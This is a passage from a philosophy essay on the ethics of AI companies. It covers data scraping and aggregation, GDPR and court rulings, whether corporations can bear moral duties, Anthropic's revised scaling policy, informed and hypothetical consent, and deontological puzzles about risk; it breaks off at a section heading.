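The usual defence of scraping, or copying web pages in bulk, is that anyone could already see the information. Thomson's remarks on gossip support this defence. Suppose acquaintances share personal facts about you that they learned without infringing your rights, and none of them betrays a confidence. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's *Thomson on privacy*, she concludes that we have no right against others "that they shall not gossip about us". *Thomson on privacy* questions why she did not appeal to a right not to suffer distress, which might at least cover cruel gossip. Pomona College's *Philosophy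 of Law Fall 2019* (2019) records a student's broader objection that you can want to control information even when other people have it too. The issue would then be one of rights over how information is used, which Thomson's cluster of rights could include.

A better reply concerns aggregation, the gathering of scattered facts into one place. The Clearview searches that named Reid and Lipps are an example. Judge Hamilton (2026), ruling on a lawsuit against the company, explained that a search returns all the other pictures of the person in the database, with links to the public web pages they came from, which can show the person's name, friends, politics and religion (*In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*). Anyone was free to look at each photograph, but nobody could have found them all by hand. People who post a picture let others look at it, but that doesn't mean they let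 a company use their face to compile everything else about them.

The aggregation argument is strong against face search and against models that assemble a profile of a named person on request. It is weaker against training itself, which usually mixes one person's posts with billions of others without building a profile of that person.

### What European and American law protects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, even data that is public. Consent is one basis, but a company that wants to train on the data of millions of people will usually rely on another, its "legitimate interest". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) divides this into three tests. The company must have a lawful, clearly stated interest that is "real and present, not speculative". It must need the data, meaning that no less intrusive method would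 work as well. And the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

An interest in building a chatbot can pass the first test. A firm that gave its interest as lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would have more trouble showing that the interest was not "speculative", so an ordinary commercial aim may serve it better in court.

Much of the argument is about the third test, in which regulators consider whether people could reasonably have expected their data to be used this way. That depends on where they posted, whether they have any relationship with the company, and whether they know the data is online. A line in a privacy policy is not enough to create the expectation. A company can improve its position by replacing real names with invented ones, leaving out sensitive websites, skipping sites that opt out of crawling, or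 letting people object before it collects anything. If it breaks the law, a regulator may order it to delete the dataset or even the model. But the EDPB thinks that if the finished model is anonymous, the unlawful collection does not make it unlawful to keep using the model.

The German court OLG Köln applied these tests in *KI-Trainingsdatensatz* (2025). A consumer association had asked it to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to begin. It reasoned that anyone could already find the posts with a search engine, that Meta would remove some identifying details, and that users had about six weeks to object. It accepted that people who had posted before 26 June 2024, when Meta had first planned to begin, could not have expected this use, but for them it treated the right to object as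 the deciding factor in Meta's favour.

The ruling is weakest on people who appear in somebody else's posts. The court admitted that they can't object effectively, but it allowed the training because it thought the intrusion slight. The GDPR also forbids most uses of data about matters such as health or religion. heise online's *Cologne ruling* explains that the court applied an exception for facts that users had "manifestly made public" about themselves. For facts about third parties, the court held that the ban takes effect only once the person asks for removal. The decision is provisional because it came from urgent proceedings, in which the court could not consult the European Court of Justice. It also gives little support to the example firm, because the judges considered web scraping a much more serious intrusion than Meta's plan, since Meta's safeguards would not work there. They added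 that the AI industry's habit of scraping does not determine what people may legitimately expect.

The European Commission wanted to settle the matter with legislation that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI, subject to conditions, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The EU's member states rejected the new article, 88c, in a compromise text of 15 April 2026, although the data protection authorities had supported the change if it came with safeguards, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports. In May, Euronews' *Imperfect AI omnibus arrives all eyes turn to digital omnibus* (2026) still expected a fight over the article. By June, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), on the blog Truth on the Market, which had recommended the article, treated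 it as a missed chance. Agence Europe's headline overstates the effect, because without the new article companies would still have the existing rule on legitimate interest, which the EDPB and the Cologne court both think can cover training.

American law has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so people's legal protection depends heavily on where they live, as the Clearview lawsuit shows. An Illinois statute on biometric data, such as the measurements Clearview's software takes from a face, provides for damages of $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. People in most other states could claim only that Clearview had unfairly enriched itself, a claim Hamilton called speculative because Clearview had taken only pictures that were already public. Clearview could not pay much in cash, so the settlement offered the victims the equivalent of a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth perhaps $52 million.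 Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everybody else one.

A district judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but on 13 July 2026 the appeals court threw out the approval and sent the case back, because nobody who stood to get a single share had taken part in dividing the money. The court did not object to the stake, or to the lack of new limits on Clearview's business. Two members of the class had complained that their compensation would grow with the practice they wanted to stop. That seems to me a serious moral complaint, since compensation is supposed to repair an infringement, and this kind gives victims a reason to hope for more infringements.

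Even a strong law may not help people much against a company abroad. Italy fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022 and ordered it to delete Italians' data. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* reported in 2025 that the company had neither paid the fine nor deleted the data.

### How strong the claim is at each step

The nurse's claim against copying is weak. Copying clearly violates her right only on the control account, and on that account it is hard to explain why her neighbour may remember what she told him. But the EDPB points out that indiscriminate collection can make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves, which would harm the forum's future users even if nobody at the firm read the posts. A modest public benefit might override her claim against copying, provided the firm leaves out health forums when it can and honours objections.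 Her claim against storage grows stronger the longer the firm keeps the data, because thieves have more time to steal it.

Copying private messages without permission is wrong on Thomson's account because of how the developer acquires them, and it is also wrong on the control and context accounts. Even on the access account, the developer exposes people to a risk they had no reason to take. A general benefit to the public does little to justify this to people who took care to keep their messages private.

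The strength of a person's claim against training depends on how likely the model is to reproduce their data. If the firm removes duplicates and masks names, almost the nurse's only complaint is that it uses her words for a purpose she never chose. If it trains carelessly on a file of addresses, everyone in the file has a substantial complaint even before the model reveals any address, much as pedestrians can complain about a drunk driver who happens to miss them.

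Models can do the most damage when they infer or reproduce personal information. A model that gives a woman's new address to a violent former husband endangers her life, and her claim against that is nearly as strong as her right not to be attacked. A guess about someone's illness matters less if nobody acts on it, but it matters a great deal once an employer does. People's claims over their face measurements are also among the strongest, because they cannot change their faces as they could a phone number.

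The firm may need a great deal of text to build a model and research its safety, which gives it some excuse for copying public pages. But no safety research requires the finished model to reveal the nurse's medical history to strangers.

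## Whether a company can be bound by moral constraints

Before the example firm copied the nurse's post, an engineer wrote the crawler, a manager approved the list of websites, and the directors approved the budget. We would naturally say that the firm used her words without asking. But if only human beings can have duties, her complaint must be against one of these people, and each can say that somebody else made the decision that mattered.

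A moral constraint can bind a company, its directors and its employees at the same time. An engineer who would wrong a nurse by copying her private messages on his own initiative also wrongs her if his manager tells him to do it, because the instruction doesn't take away her right. Philosophers disagree about whether the company has duties of its own, beyond those of the people in it.

### How a company could be an agent

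Peter French gave an early defence of the idea in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). Every company has what he calls an internal decision structure, which includes a chart of who may decide what and policies by which people recognise a decision as the company's. When a purchasing manager signs a contract in the approved way, her signature is also an act of the company, and the company's reason for it can differ from hers. For example, she may sign a contract for photos because she wants to go home, while the company buys them because it needs more.

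Christian List and Philip Pettit give a more exact argument that a company can be an agent in *Group Agency* (2011). An agent has goals and beliefs, and it acts on its beliefs to pursue its goals. A company's goals can outlast everyone who worked there when it adopted them. It uses votes, committees and delegated powers to turn information into decisions and to check new decisions against old ones. List and Pettit also need to show that a company's judgements can differ from those of its members, since otherwise "the company believes" would only be shorthand for what most of the directors believe. They do so with a voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma.

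Suppose the example firm has a rule that it will suspend a police department if the department has arrested someone on a match alone and has not changed its procedures since. All three directors accept the rule, but they disagree about the facts of one case:

| | Arrest on a match alone? | Procedures unchanged? | Suspend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
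| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. If the board votes only on the suspension, it keeps the customer, even though most directors think that the arrest happened as alleged and most think that nothing has changed. If it votes on each of the two conditions and applies its rule, it suspends the customer against the wishes of two of the three directors. If there is a third condition, such as that the firm has already warned the department, and each director rejects a different condition, then every condition passes by two votes to one and the firm suspends a customer whom all three directors want to keep.

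List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No method can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it gives every member an equal say and settles every question in the same way, by the votes on that question alone. A board that wants to be consistent must sometimes accept an answer that follows from its earlier judgements, even though its members would have voted it down. The company then holds a view that we can't find by asking the directors one at a time.

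Some agents, such as cats, have goals but are not morally responsible for what they do. List and Pettit add that a responsible agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes. Volkswagen seems to have met these conditions when it programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. The extra pollution harmed other people, the company had the evidence it needed to see that cheating was wrong, and nobody forced it to cheat.

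### The case that only people act

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* traces the dispute to a deeper one about whether facts about individuals can in principle explain everything that groups do. In a well-known 1983 attack on corporate responsibility, the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued that we are responsible only for acts that we begin with our own bodies. A company has no body, so on his view the employees who type its code and sign its contracts are the ones who act.

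Moen (2023) objects in *Against Corporate Responsibility* that the voting argument overlooks how members behave strategically. Baker wants to keep the customer and knows that the board votes on the conditions, so he can say he doubts the arrest rested on a match alone, even though he believes it did. That condition then fails by two votes to one, and the customer stays. If Baker could have blocked the suspension but chose not to, he can hardly say that the company suspended the customer without him. On Moen's view, members are responsible for what their group does because they control what it comes to believe.

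This is convincing for three directors who know each other's opinions. It is less convincing for a company of several thousand people, most of whom can't foresee how their own small decision will combine with everyone else's. Even if the members are fully responsible, the company may be responsible too, just as the police and a vendor can both be to blame for one arrest. But Moen's argument does show that a director can't excuse herself by saying that the decision was the company's and not hers.

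Individualists also worry that talk of corporate duties hides the people responsible. A company can pay a fine out of its shareholders' money while the executives who made the decision keep their bonuses. But blaming only the executives leaves the victims with too little. Infringing a right creates a duty to compensate, and ten years later the engineer and the manager may both have left, while the company still has the money and the nurse's post. An individualist can accept this and say that the duty falls on whoever runs the company at the time. So on either view someone must respect the constraint and someone must make amends, and the directors cannot escape these duties by pointing out that a company is not a person.

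### Whether a company may put itself first

People are allowed to put their own lives first to some extent. You don't have to give away every spare dollar, even if strangers need it more. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler explains this with a personal prerogative, a permission to give your own interests more weight than an impartial observer would. If you could give your interests ten times as much weight as other people's, you could keep $1,000 unless giving it up would do others more than $10,000 worth of good.

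With the same permission, companies could refuse many precautions. Suppose that the reforms that would cut the example firm's wrongful arrests from five a year to one would also cost it $500,000 a year in profit. Value each arrest at $200,000, which is what the sheriff's office paid Randal Reid. Avoiding four arrests is then worth

4 × $200,000 = $800,000 a year.

The reforms are worth more than they cost if everyone's interests count equally. If the firm could count its own losses ten times over, they would come to $5 million, and it could refuse. This calculation leaves out any good the firm does with its profit. It is also generous to the firm, because it treats keeping innocent people out of jail as a favour to them.

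Collins, in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?*, argues that companies, states and charities have no such permission. She considers three defences that philosophers have given of the permission for people, and argues that none of them applies to organisations. One, from Garrett Cullity, relies on what we owe each other. If I ought to help you find a long-lost friend, then it must be all right for you to look for him, and for me to pursue similar projects. But few of us think that companies have to help each other with their projects. Another, from Liam Murphy, appeals to fairness, because people who do their share should not have to make up for those who don't. Collins replies that fairness among oil companies may require all of them to change their business. The same reply applies to an AI developer that complains of having to be more careful than its rivals, since fairness might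 require them all to be careful.

Scheffler and Bernard Williams base the permission on the value of having projects and a point of view of one's own. Many philosophers think this value depends on consciousness, which companies lack. Collins prefers a different reason for denying companies the permission. A company's founders design and impose from outside the procedure by which the company forms its aims, whereas parents can't do this to a child. This seems the weaker reason, because an old company may have rewritten its procedures many times since its founders died. The argument from consciousness is simpler. When a company fails, its workers and owners may suffer, but nothing is bad for the company itself in the way that losing a career is bad for a person.

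Collins was earlier more open to the opposite view. She cites *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations* (Collins and Lawford-Smith 2015) for the idea that an oil company's basic aim of finding oil might limit its moral obligations. In the later paper she allows companies only two kinds of complaint, that they are unable to do what we ask or that doing it would burden other people too much. Those people include a company's own employees who would lose their jobs.

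Her argument covers demanding duties, such as a duty to help the poor or give up a line of business, but not whether a company may harm people. But if a firm cannot put its own aims ahead of helping people, it has even less justification for harming them to advance those aims. Even a prerogative to give its own interests extra weight would not do much to excuse the harm. The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out that if all we had was such a prerogative, someone who may keep $10,000 rather than save a stranger's life could also kill the stranger to gain $10,000. Since nobody accepts that, even people need a separate justification for doing harm.

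A person may do a good deal to save her own life, but organisations have no right to life, as Lovett and Riedener (2021) observe in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, even though we can owe them gratitude or have to keep our promises to them. An AI company that says it must take part in a race or go out of business has therefore not yet given a reason to infringe anyone's rights. It has to show how its closure would affect people. The claim that its research saves 8,000 expected lives a year is at least the right kind of reason.

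### Keeping a rule when it becomes expensive

A company may have duties and still drop its good intentions when they become too burdensome. A well-documented example is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The policy, first published in September 2023, is a set of voluntary rules that originally required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation. Version 3.0, which took effect on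 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment.

The earlier policy did affect the company's conduct. Anthropic (2026) says that it built better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons in order to comply, and that it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. It also says that the costs were reasonable, so this was not a severe test. It expected much greater difficulty at higher levels, and cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that protecting a model from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic changed the rules before it reached those levels. It had also become hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was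 also inconclusive.

If a company really cannot provide the safeguards, Collins would excuse it from providing them. That does not excuse it from pausing, because a developer can stop training new models, and one that already sells models can stay in business while it does. Anthropic gives a different reason for not pausing alone. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). This argument is about everyone's safety, so Collins's objection to corporate self-interest does not apply to it.

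Other explanations were less clear. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competition might matter to a company because falling behind means losing influence over safety standards, or because it means losing money. The two usually go together, so it is hard for outsiders, and perhaps for the company itself, to know which reason was decisive.

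Anthropic repealed a rule. None of these accounts describes the company continuing to train a model when the rule required it to stop, so they don't show that it broke its pledge. Whether the repeal wronged anyone depends on whether the rule was a promise. A company may revise its own policy, but it is bound by a promise until the person who received it releases the company. Anthropic says that it always planned the policy as "a living document", but someone who took a job there because of the pledge, or who thought that it made legislation less urgent, might reasonably have taken it as a promise.

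The episode gives us good reason not to rely on rules that a company can repeal by itself. A board member told Semafor's readers, in effect, that the new policy was meant not to bind the company, since it avoids "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens. Under version 3.0 Anthropic publishes goals that it calls "nonbinding", grades its own progress, and publishes a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. Public criticism can make a lapse embarrassing, but it is much weaker than a rule that an outsider can enforce. The example firm could go further by promising in its contracts to pay a fixed sum to anyone wrongly arrested after a search, and by giving that person the right to sue for it.

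None of this shows that companies cannot respect constraints. Collins points out that almost every organisation has ways to change its own rules, so it can seldom use them as an excuse for acting badly. The right not to be wrongfully jailed also doesn't depend on a company's policy, so people arrested by police departments still have that right if the board repeals its rule about suspending those departments.

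### When every team did its job

A large company can also infringe rights without anyone in it deciding to. Suppose the example firm's engineers set the cut-off to allow one false match in a million comparisons, with a town of 100,000 photos in mind. There, only about one search in ten would return a false candidate. A year later the sales team signs up a state agency with 10 million photos, where the same setting gives about ten false candidates per search. Meanwhile, the design team has changed the screen to show only the top name, because customers complained of clutter. Each team's decision was reasonable on its own, but together they have given police a single name that is quite likely to be wrong.

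Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a serious harm for which nobody seems to bear enough blame. If a company had all the facts but no single employee did, defenders of corporate agency can fill the gap by blaming the company. Individualists can answer that the blame belongs to whoever organised the teams so that nobody would put the facts together. This answer is often right, but it is hard to apply a year later if no one remembers who assumed what.

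A record of decisions would help if it included, for every choice that could harm people outside the firm, who made it, what they assumed, which harms they knew about, which safer options they rejected and why, and whom colleagues must tell if an assumption stops being true. Had the salesperson read an entry such as "cut-off tested for up to 100,000 photos; ask engineering before selling to anyone larger", she would either have asked or have known that she was ignoring a warning. Board minutes should likewise record each director's answer on every condition as well as on the conclusion. The board would then see when its judgements conflict, and Baker would have to put his false answer in writing, next to the evidence against it.

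One of Anthropic's published goals is to build "comprehensive, centralized records" of its critical development work, and to have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. The company could use such records to catch an employee who steals a model. But a man in jail could not use them to find out who had assumed that a database would be small, unless the company also wrote down its assumptions about the people its products affect.

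Companies have a motive to leave details out of such records, because a victim's lawyers may read them. A firm could reduce that motive by naming one director to approve each product as a whole and answer for any decision the record doesn't explain.

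## What consent covers, and the people who never gave it

A boxer may hit his opponent in the ring because the opponent has agreed to it, but that agreement doesn't cover hitting him in the car park afterwards. If everyone the example firm affects had agreed to what it does to them, none of them would have a complaint, and the firm would not need to justify its actions by the 8,000 lives it saves in expectation.

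Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes consent as a normative power, which lets you change what other people may do to you by deciding that they may. He quotes the legal theorist Heidi Hurd, who wrote that consent turns "a kidnapping into a Sunday drive". The power belongs to whoever holds the right. If you lend someone your bicycle, their trip doesn't have to do enough good to justify taking it.

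### When consent counts

In another article, Enoch suggests that consent may need to be free and informed to matter. In medicine, for example, a patient validly agrees to an operation only if the surgeon has told her about the main risks and she has understood them. A surgeon who hands her forty pages of accurate statistics may have told her the risks without her understanding them. She must also be free to refuse. Her illness may make refusal a terrible choice, but the surgeon must not make it worse by threatening to withhold her painkillers. Her consent also covers only the operation she agreed to. If she agrees to have her appendix removed and the surgeon takes a kidney as well, he wrongs her even if he operates well.

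Taylor disputes the condition about information in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, arguing that a person's decision can be fully her own even if she is ignorant or mistaken about what she is choosing. This is plausible for a patient who tells her surgeon to do what he thinks best and spare her the details. But a surgeon who hides a risk from his patient wrongs her by deceiving her, whether or not her decision was her own.

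### Clicking "I agree"

Companies usually obtain consent through terms of service. To test whether people read what they agree to, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to the consumer-law blogger Jeff Sovern. They could open the privacy policy or accept it unseen with a "quick join" button, and 74 per cent chose the button. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which was about 8,000 words long and would have taken about half an hour to read at a normal speed. Everyone then saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, though they would have taken about 16 minutes to read.

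Ninety-seven per cent of participants accepted the policy, and 93 per cent accepted the terms. The researchers had planted clauses that let NameDrop share users' data with employers and with the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service, and that required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Users without children would remain bound until 2050. Ninety-eight per cent of participants missed these clauses.

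The students had little reason to be careful, since no court would enforce the clause about children. But the researchers later ran a similar test on 500 people aged 50 or over, and *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* reports that 77.6 per cent accepted the privacy policy without opening it. This time the terms demanded a kidney or another body part, and 83.4 per cent agreed, according to York University's *service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022).

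It would be unfair to call these people foolish, since nobody can spend 45 minutes reading the policies of every website. In a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar (2016) quotes a student who found it a hassle to read "boring pages about privacy and security" on the way to something more interesting. He concludes that shorter or clearer policies would not be enough, because people see any notice as an obstacle. In ProMarket, he also blames companies, whose sign-up buttons help people skip the documents.

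People who click to accept terms therefore usually don't understand what they are agreeing to. Whether they agree freely depends on the service. Most people can do without a particular chatbot, but Derek Mobley could have avoided Workday's software only by giving up on every employer that used it. The biggest problem is the scope of the consent. NameDrop's terms included a warning that shared data might affect a user's job applications, bank loans, university entrance, travel and treatment by the criminal justice system. Someone who joins a network to talk to friends has not agreed, in any morally relevant sense, to have her data used to refuse her a loan.

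Clicking "agree" still gives some consent, because people who sign documents unread know that they are accepting ordinary terms. A user of the example firm's model can expect the firm to store her messages long enough to answer them. If the firm also wants to train on them, it could tell her so in one sentence beside the box where she types, and give her a switch to turn training off. If she then leaves training on, the firm can fairly claim her consent to it, but not to a use that she would be astonished to discover.

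### People who signed nothing

Many of the people whom AI systems harm were never asked for their consent. A cousin posts a wedding photograph, and a guest's face ends up in a database that the police search. A woman asks a chatbot how to support her sister after a miscarriage and includes her sister's name. AI systems can also harm those who appear in no conversation, such as a job applicant or an organisation whose computers a developer's safety test reaches by accident.

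The cousin accepted a social network's terms, the woman accepted the chatbot's, and the police department signed a contract. But only the person who holds a claim can waive it, or someone entitled to act for her, as a parent may be for a small child. A householder can invite a visitor in, but she can't give him permission to go through her lodger's desk. Likewise, the woman can let the firm keep what she reveals about herself, but she can't waive her sister's claims.

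A firm might try to solve this by making users promise that they have permission to share what they type. The firm could then blame the user if the sister complains, but it still wouldn't have her consent, and it knows that people ask for advice about their relatives without consulting them first. The better course is to need less consent, for instance by leaving conversations about other people's health out of the training data. The strength of the sister's remaining claim would then depend on what the firm does with her story, as was true of the nurse's post.

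Taking part in modern life is not tacit consent to risks that people don't know about or can't avoid. A footballer accepts the risk of a bad tackle without signing anything, but he knows about the tackles and can stay off the pitch. David Hume observed that people cannot consent to a government unless they know they are doing so and intend it, and the same holds for face databases. Robert Dillon could have done very little, short of never being photographed, to keep a machine in Jacksonville from comparing his face with a stranger's.

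### What people would have agreed to

A firm without people's consent may still say that they would have given it. Doctors rely on this when they give blood to an unconscious patient. The example firm could argue along similar lines, since its research lowers everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe. Suppose that it sells its face-matching software in a country of 330 million people, all equally likely to be among the five whom the police wrongly arrest each year. Then each person faces these two changes:

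- her chance of wrongful arrest rises by 5/330,000,000, or one in 66 million;
- her chance of dying in an extinction falls by one in a million.

The second change is 66 times as large as the first, and most people would much rather be arrested than killed. If the firm's figures are right, a selfish and well-informed citizen would prefer a world with the firm to one without it. (She would like a firm that also took cheap precautions even better, so the comparison does not excuse carelessness.)

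The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked arguments of this form in *The Original Position*. He was criticizing John Rawls, who held that just principles are those that people would choose if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin answered that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but luckily for you nobody made the offer, and on Tuesday you learn that the painting is valuable. No court should make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have accepted that price on Monday.

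Dworkin allows that the unconscious patient is different, because she would say yes *at the time* and in the circumstances in which the doctor acts, so she loses nothing by not being asked. The firm's plan is closer to the painting example. Dworkin also distinguishes what is in your interest before a horse race, given the odds, from what is in your interest once a horse has stumbled. Dillon might have gained from the firm's existence when his chance of arrest was one in 66 million. By the time an officer was asking a judge for a warrant to arrest him, the odds had changed, and nothing he would have accepted beforehand gave the officer a reason to leave out the evidence that he was innocent.

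Enoch sets out a more general objection, which he thinks sometimes fails. If people would agree to a policy because it lowers their risk of death, then the lower risk justifies the policy and the imagined agreement adds nothing. He thinks imagined agreement does matter when, for example, two unconscious patients have the same injury but one belongs to a religion that forbids transfusions. The medical reasons are the same for both, but how a doctor should treat each patient depends partly on what she would say. Enoch explains this by dividing autonomy into two concerns. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, which is living in keeping with one's own deepest commitments, but only actual consent can serve sovereignty, which is having the final say. A firm that decides for everyone that they would accept its bargain has taken the final say away from them, even if it has guessed correctly.

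The argument need not rely on agreement, however. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is right if it is justifiable to each person, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject a principle that permits it. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) regrets choosing a name that makes people think of an agreement. So the firm could stop appealing to consent and tell each person, including the one in jail, "We improved your chances." Philosophers now disagree about whether that kind of answer is good enough for constraints in general.

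### People in suitcases

In the paper *People in Suitcases*, the philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk argues that it is. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) sets out the argument at length in *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* and considers it unanswerable.

Kowalczyk adapts a well-known variant of the trolley case. A trolley is about to kill two people on a track, and you can stop it only by pushing a third person off a footbridge into its path. Deontologists, the philosophers who believe in constraints, say you may not push. In the adapted version, all three people are in closed suitcases, so nobody knows who is on the bridge and who is on the track. Each of them has a one in three chance of surviving if you do nothing and a two in three chance if you push the suitcase off the bridge. All three would want you to push, and so would their families.

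Suppose a deontologist agrees to push as long as the suitcases stay closed. Kowalczyk then makes the suitcase so heavy that pushing it takes an hour, and lets her see inside after half an hour. She now knows whom she is about to kill, so she must stop. The person inside is left shaken, and nobody has gained anything. She might avoid this by predicting that she will stop and therefore not starting. But in another version, she can drop the suitcase easily with a lever, either at noon or at one o'clock, and by one everybody will have looked out. Dropping it at noon forces the two survivors to listen to an hour of screaming. If she predicts that she will refuse to drop it at one, she has to drop it at noon, although nobody would have been worse off if she had waited and dropped it at one.

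She could instead make a plan at noon and follow it at one. But she would then be killing someone she can see, which is what she set out not to do. This policy could also eliminate the constraint, because almost any killing that saves more people would have been in everyone's interest at some earlier time, when nobody knew who would be where.

Suppose instead that she refuses to push even when the suitcases are closed. *Should We Wish Well to All?* (Hare 2016) argues that this is a mistake, because we may do what is best for a single person given the odds, and many such acts can add up to an act towards a group. In Hare's example, as Bentham's Bulldog describes it, a second track with its own trolley runs beside the first, with suitcases of sand in the same three positions. A button swaps person A with the sand in the matching position and topples whatever is on the second bridge. If A was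 on the track, the falling suitcase saves her. If she was on the bridge, she falls and dies. Her chance of dying drops from two in three to one in three, and nobody else's changes, so it seems you should press the button. The same is true of similar buttons for B and C. But after all three presses, everyone is on the second track and you have dropped whoever was on the bridge. So the deontologist seems to approve of each press but condemn what the three presses do together.

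### How a deontologist can answer

One answer is that the odds don't matter, because the positions are already fixed. Whoever is on the bridge will certainly live if you leave her alone and certainly die if you push her, and your ignorance does not change that. *One-by-One* (Steuwer 2020) defends a version of contractualism that discounts a person's complaint only for objective risk, meaning chances that exist in the world rather than only in someone's beliefs. On such a view, the person on the bridge keeps her full complaint against being killed.

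A case from Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, makes this answer more attractive. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of thick glass and one of ordinary glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with a permanent disfigurement. If full health is worth 10, death 0 and life with the disfigurement 9.5, you should plainly spare the one. Now make the boxes opaque, so that nobody knows who is where. Each hostage's expected score is

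25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, and

1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52 if he shoots at the others.

The reasoning that favoured pushing now implies that you should have the one person killed to spare the rest a much smaller harm. Rüger can't see why painting the glass should make that difference, and it is hard to disagree with him.

But anyone who ignores the odds has trouble explaining why ordinary medicine is permissible. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient if that raises her chance of survival from one in three to two in three, even if an undetected feature of her heart means the operation will kill her. A deontologist can say that the surgeon is weighing gains and losses within one life. Steuwer makes a related point about parents, who may put a child through a hard move to the city for her own treatment but have to think differently if the treatment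 is for her brother. The distinction between one life and several explains why one press of Hare's button is permissible and the push is not, but not how three permissible presses can add up to something forbidden. The deontologist probably has to accept an uncomfortable result there.

She can make the result less strange by comparing it with consent, where rights also sometimes make a sequence of acts wasteful. If a patient withdraws her consent halfway through a procedure, the doctor must stop where it is safe, even if she ends up worse off than if he had never begun. Kowalczyk can reply that a doctor who *knew* the patient would change her mind should not have begun, which leads back to his lever case.

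Another response is to ask the people in the suitcases, an option that is easy to forget because the suitcases are closed. If all three say yes, each has waived her claim, and you may push without giving up the constraint. If B says that she does not want anyone killed for her sake, it seems wrong to tell her that she has miscalculated her interests. Kowalczyk has shown that constraints are hard to combine with the natural thought that we should do what improves everyone's prospects, but not that constraints are an illusion. A policy that really does improve everyone's prospects is easier to defend than one that sacrifices known people for others.

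### When the likely victims are known in advance

The example firm's bargain assumed that everyone was equally likely to be arrested. In practice the police search for some groups more than others, and some algorithms make more mistakes about those groups. If all five arrests fall on a group of 33 million people, each member's risk of arrest is one in 6.6 million, which is still smaller than the one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk that the firm claims. If the group has fewer than 5 million people, the added risk of arrest is larger than that reduction. The bargain might still favour those people, since an arrest is less bad than a death, but it wouldn't if the firm had exaggerated the reduction by a factor of a thousand.

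Even when every group gains, they don't gain equally. Everyone shares the protection from catastrophe, but nearly all the people in jail come from one group. Its members can reasonably ask why the firm didn't use an algorithm that treats them like everybody else, and the firm doesn't answer that question by telling them they are still better off than they would be without it.

The philosopher Johann Frick, whose view Rüger criticises, argues that everyone's odds can justify a risk, but not when the losers are already known. Suppose a virus threatens a million children. One vaccine gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health. Another is certain to save 999,000 and to fail 1,000 whom doctors can already name. About a thousand children can be expected to die with either vaccine, but Frick would allow the first even if a third option would save every child but leave each with a paralysed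 leg. He would not allow the second, because nobody can tell the thousand named children that it was a good bet for them.

Rüger then imagines that the doctors had a list of the thousand names and lost it in a computer failure. On Frick's view, the second vaccine is now permissible, though the same children will die. A decision-maker could therefore improve his moral position by not knowing who will die, and *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* raises the same worry about keeping the suitcases shut. Frick accepts ignorance as an excuse when finding out would be very expensive. A face-matching vendor can hardly use that excuse, because testing for differences between groups is routine. If it chooses not to run the tests, it should have to answer for its errors as though it knew which groups they would affect.

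### Voting instead of asking

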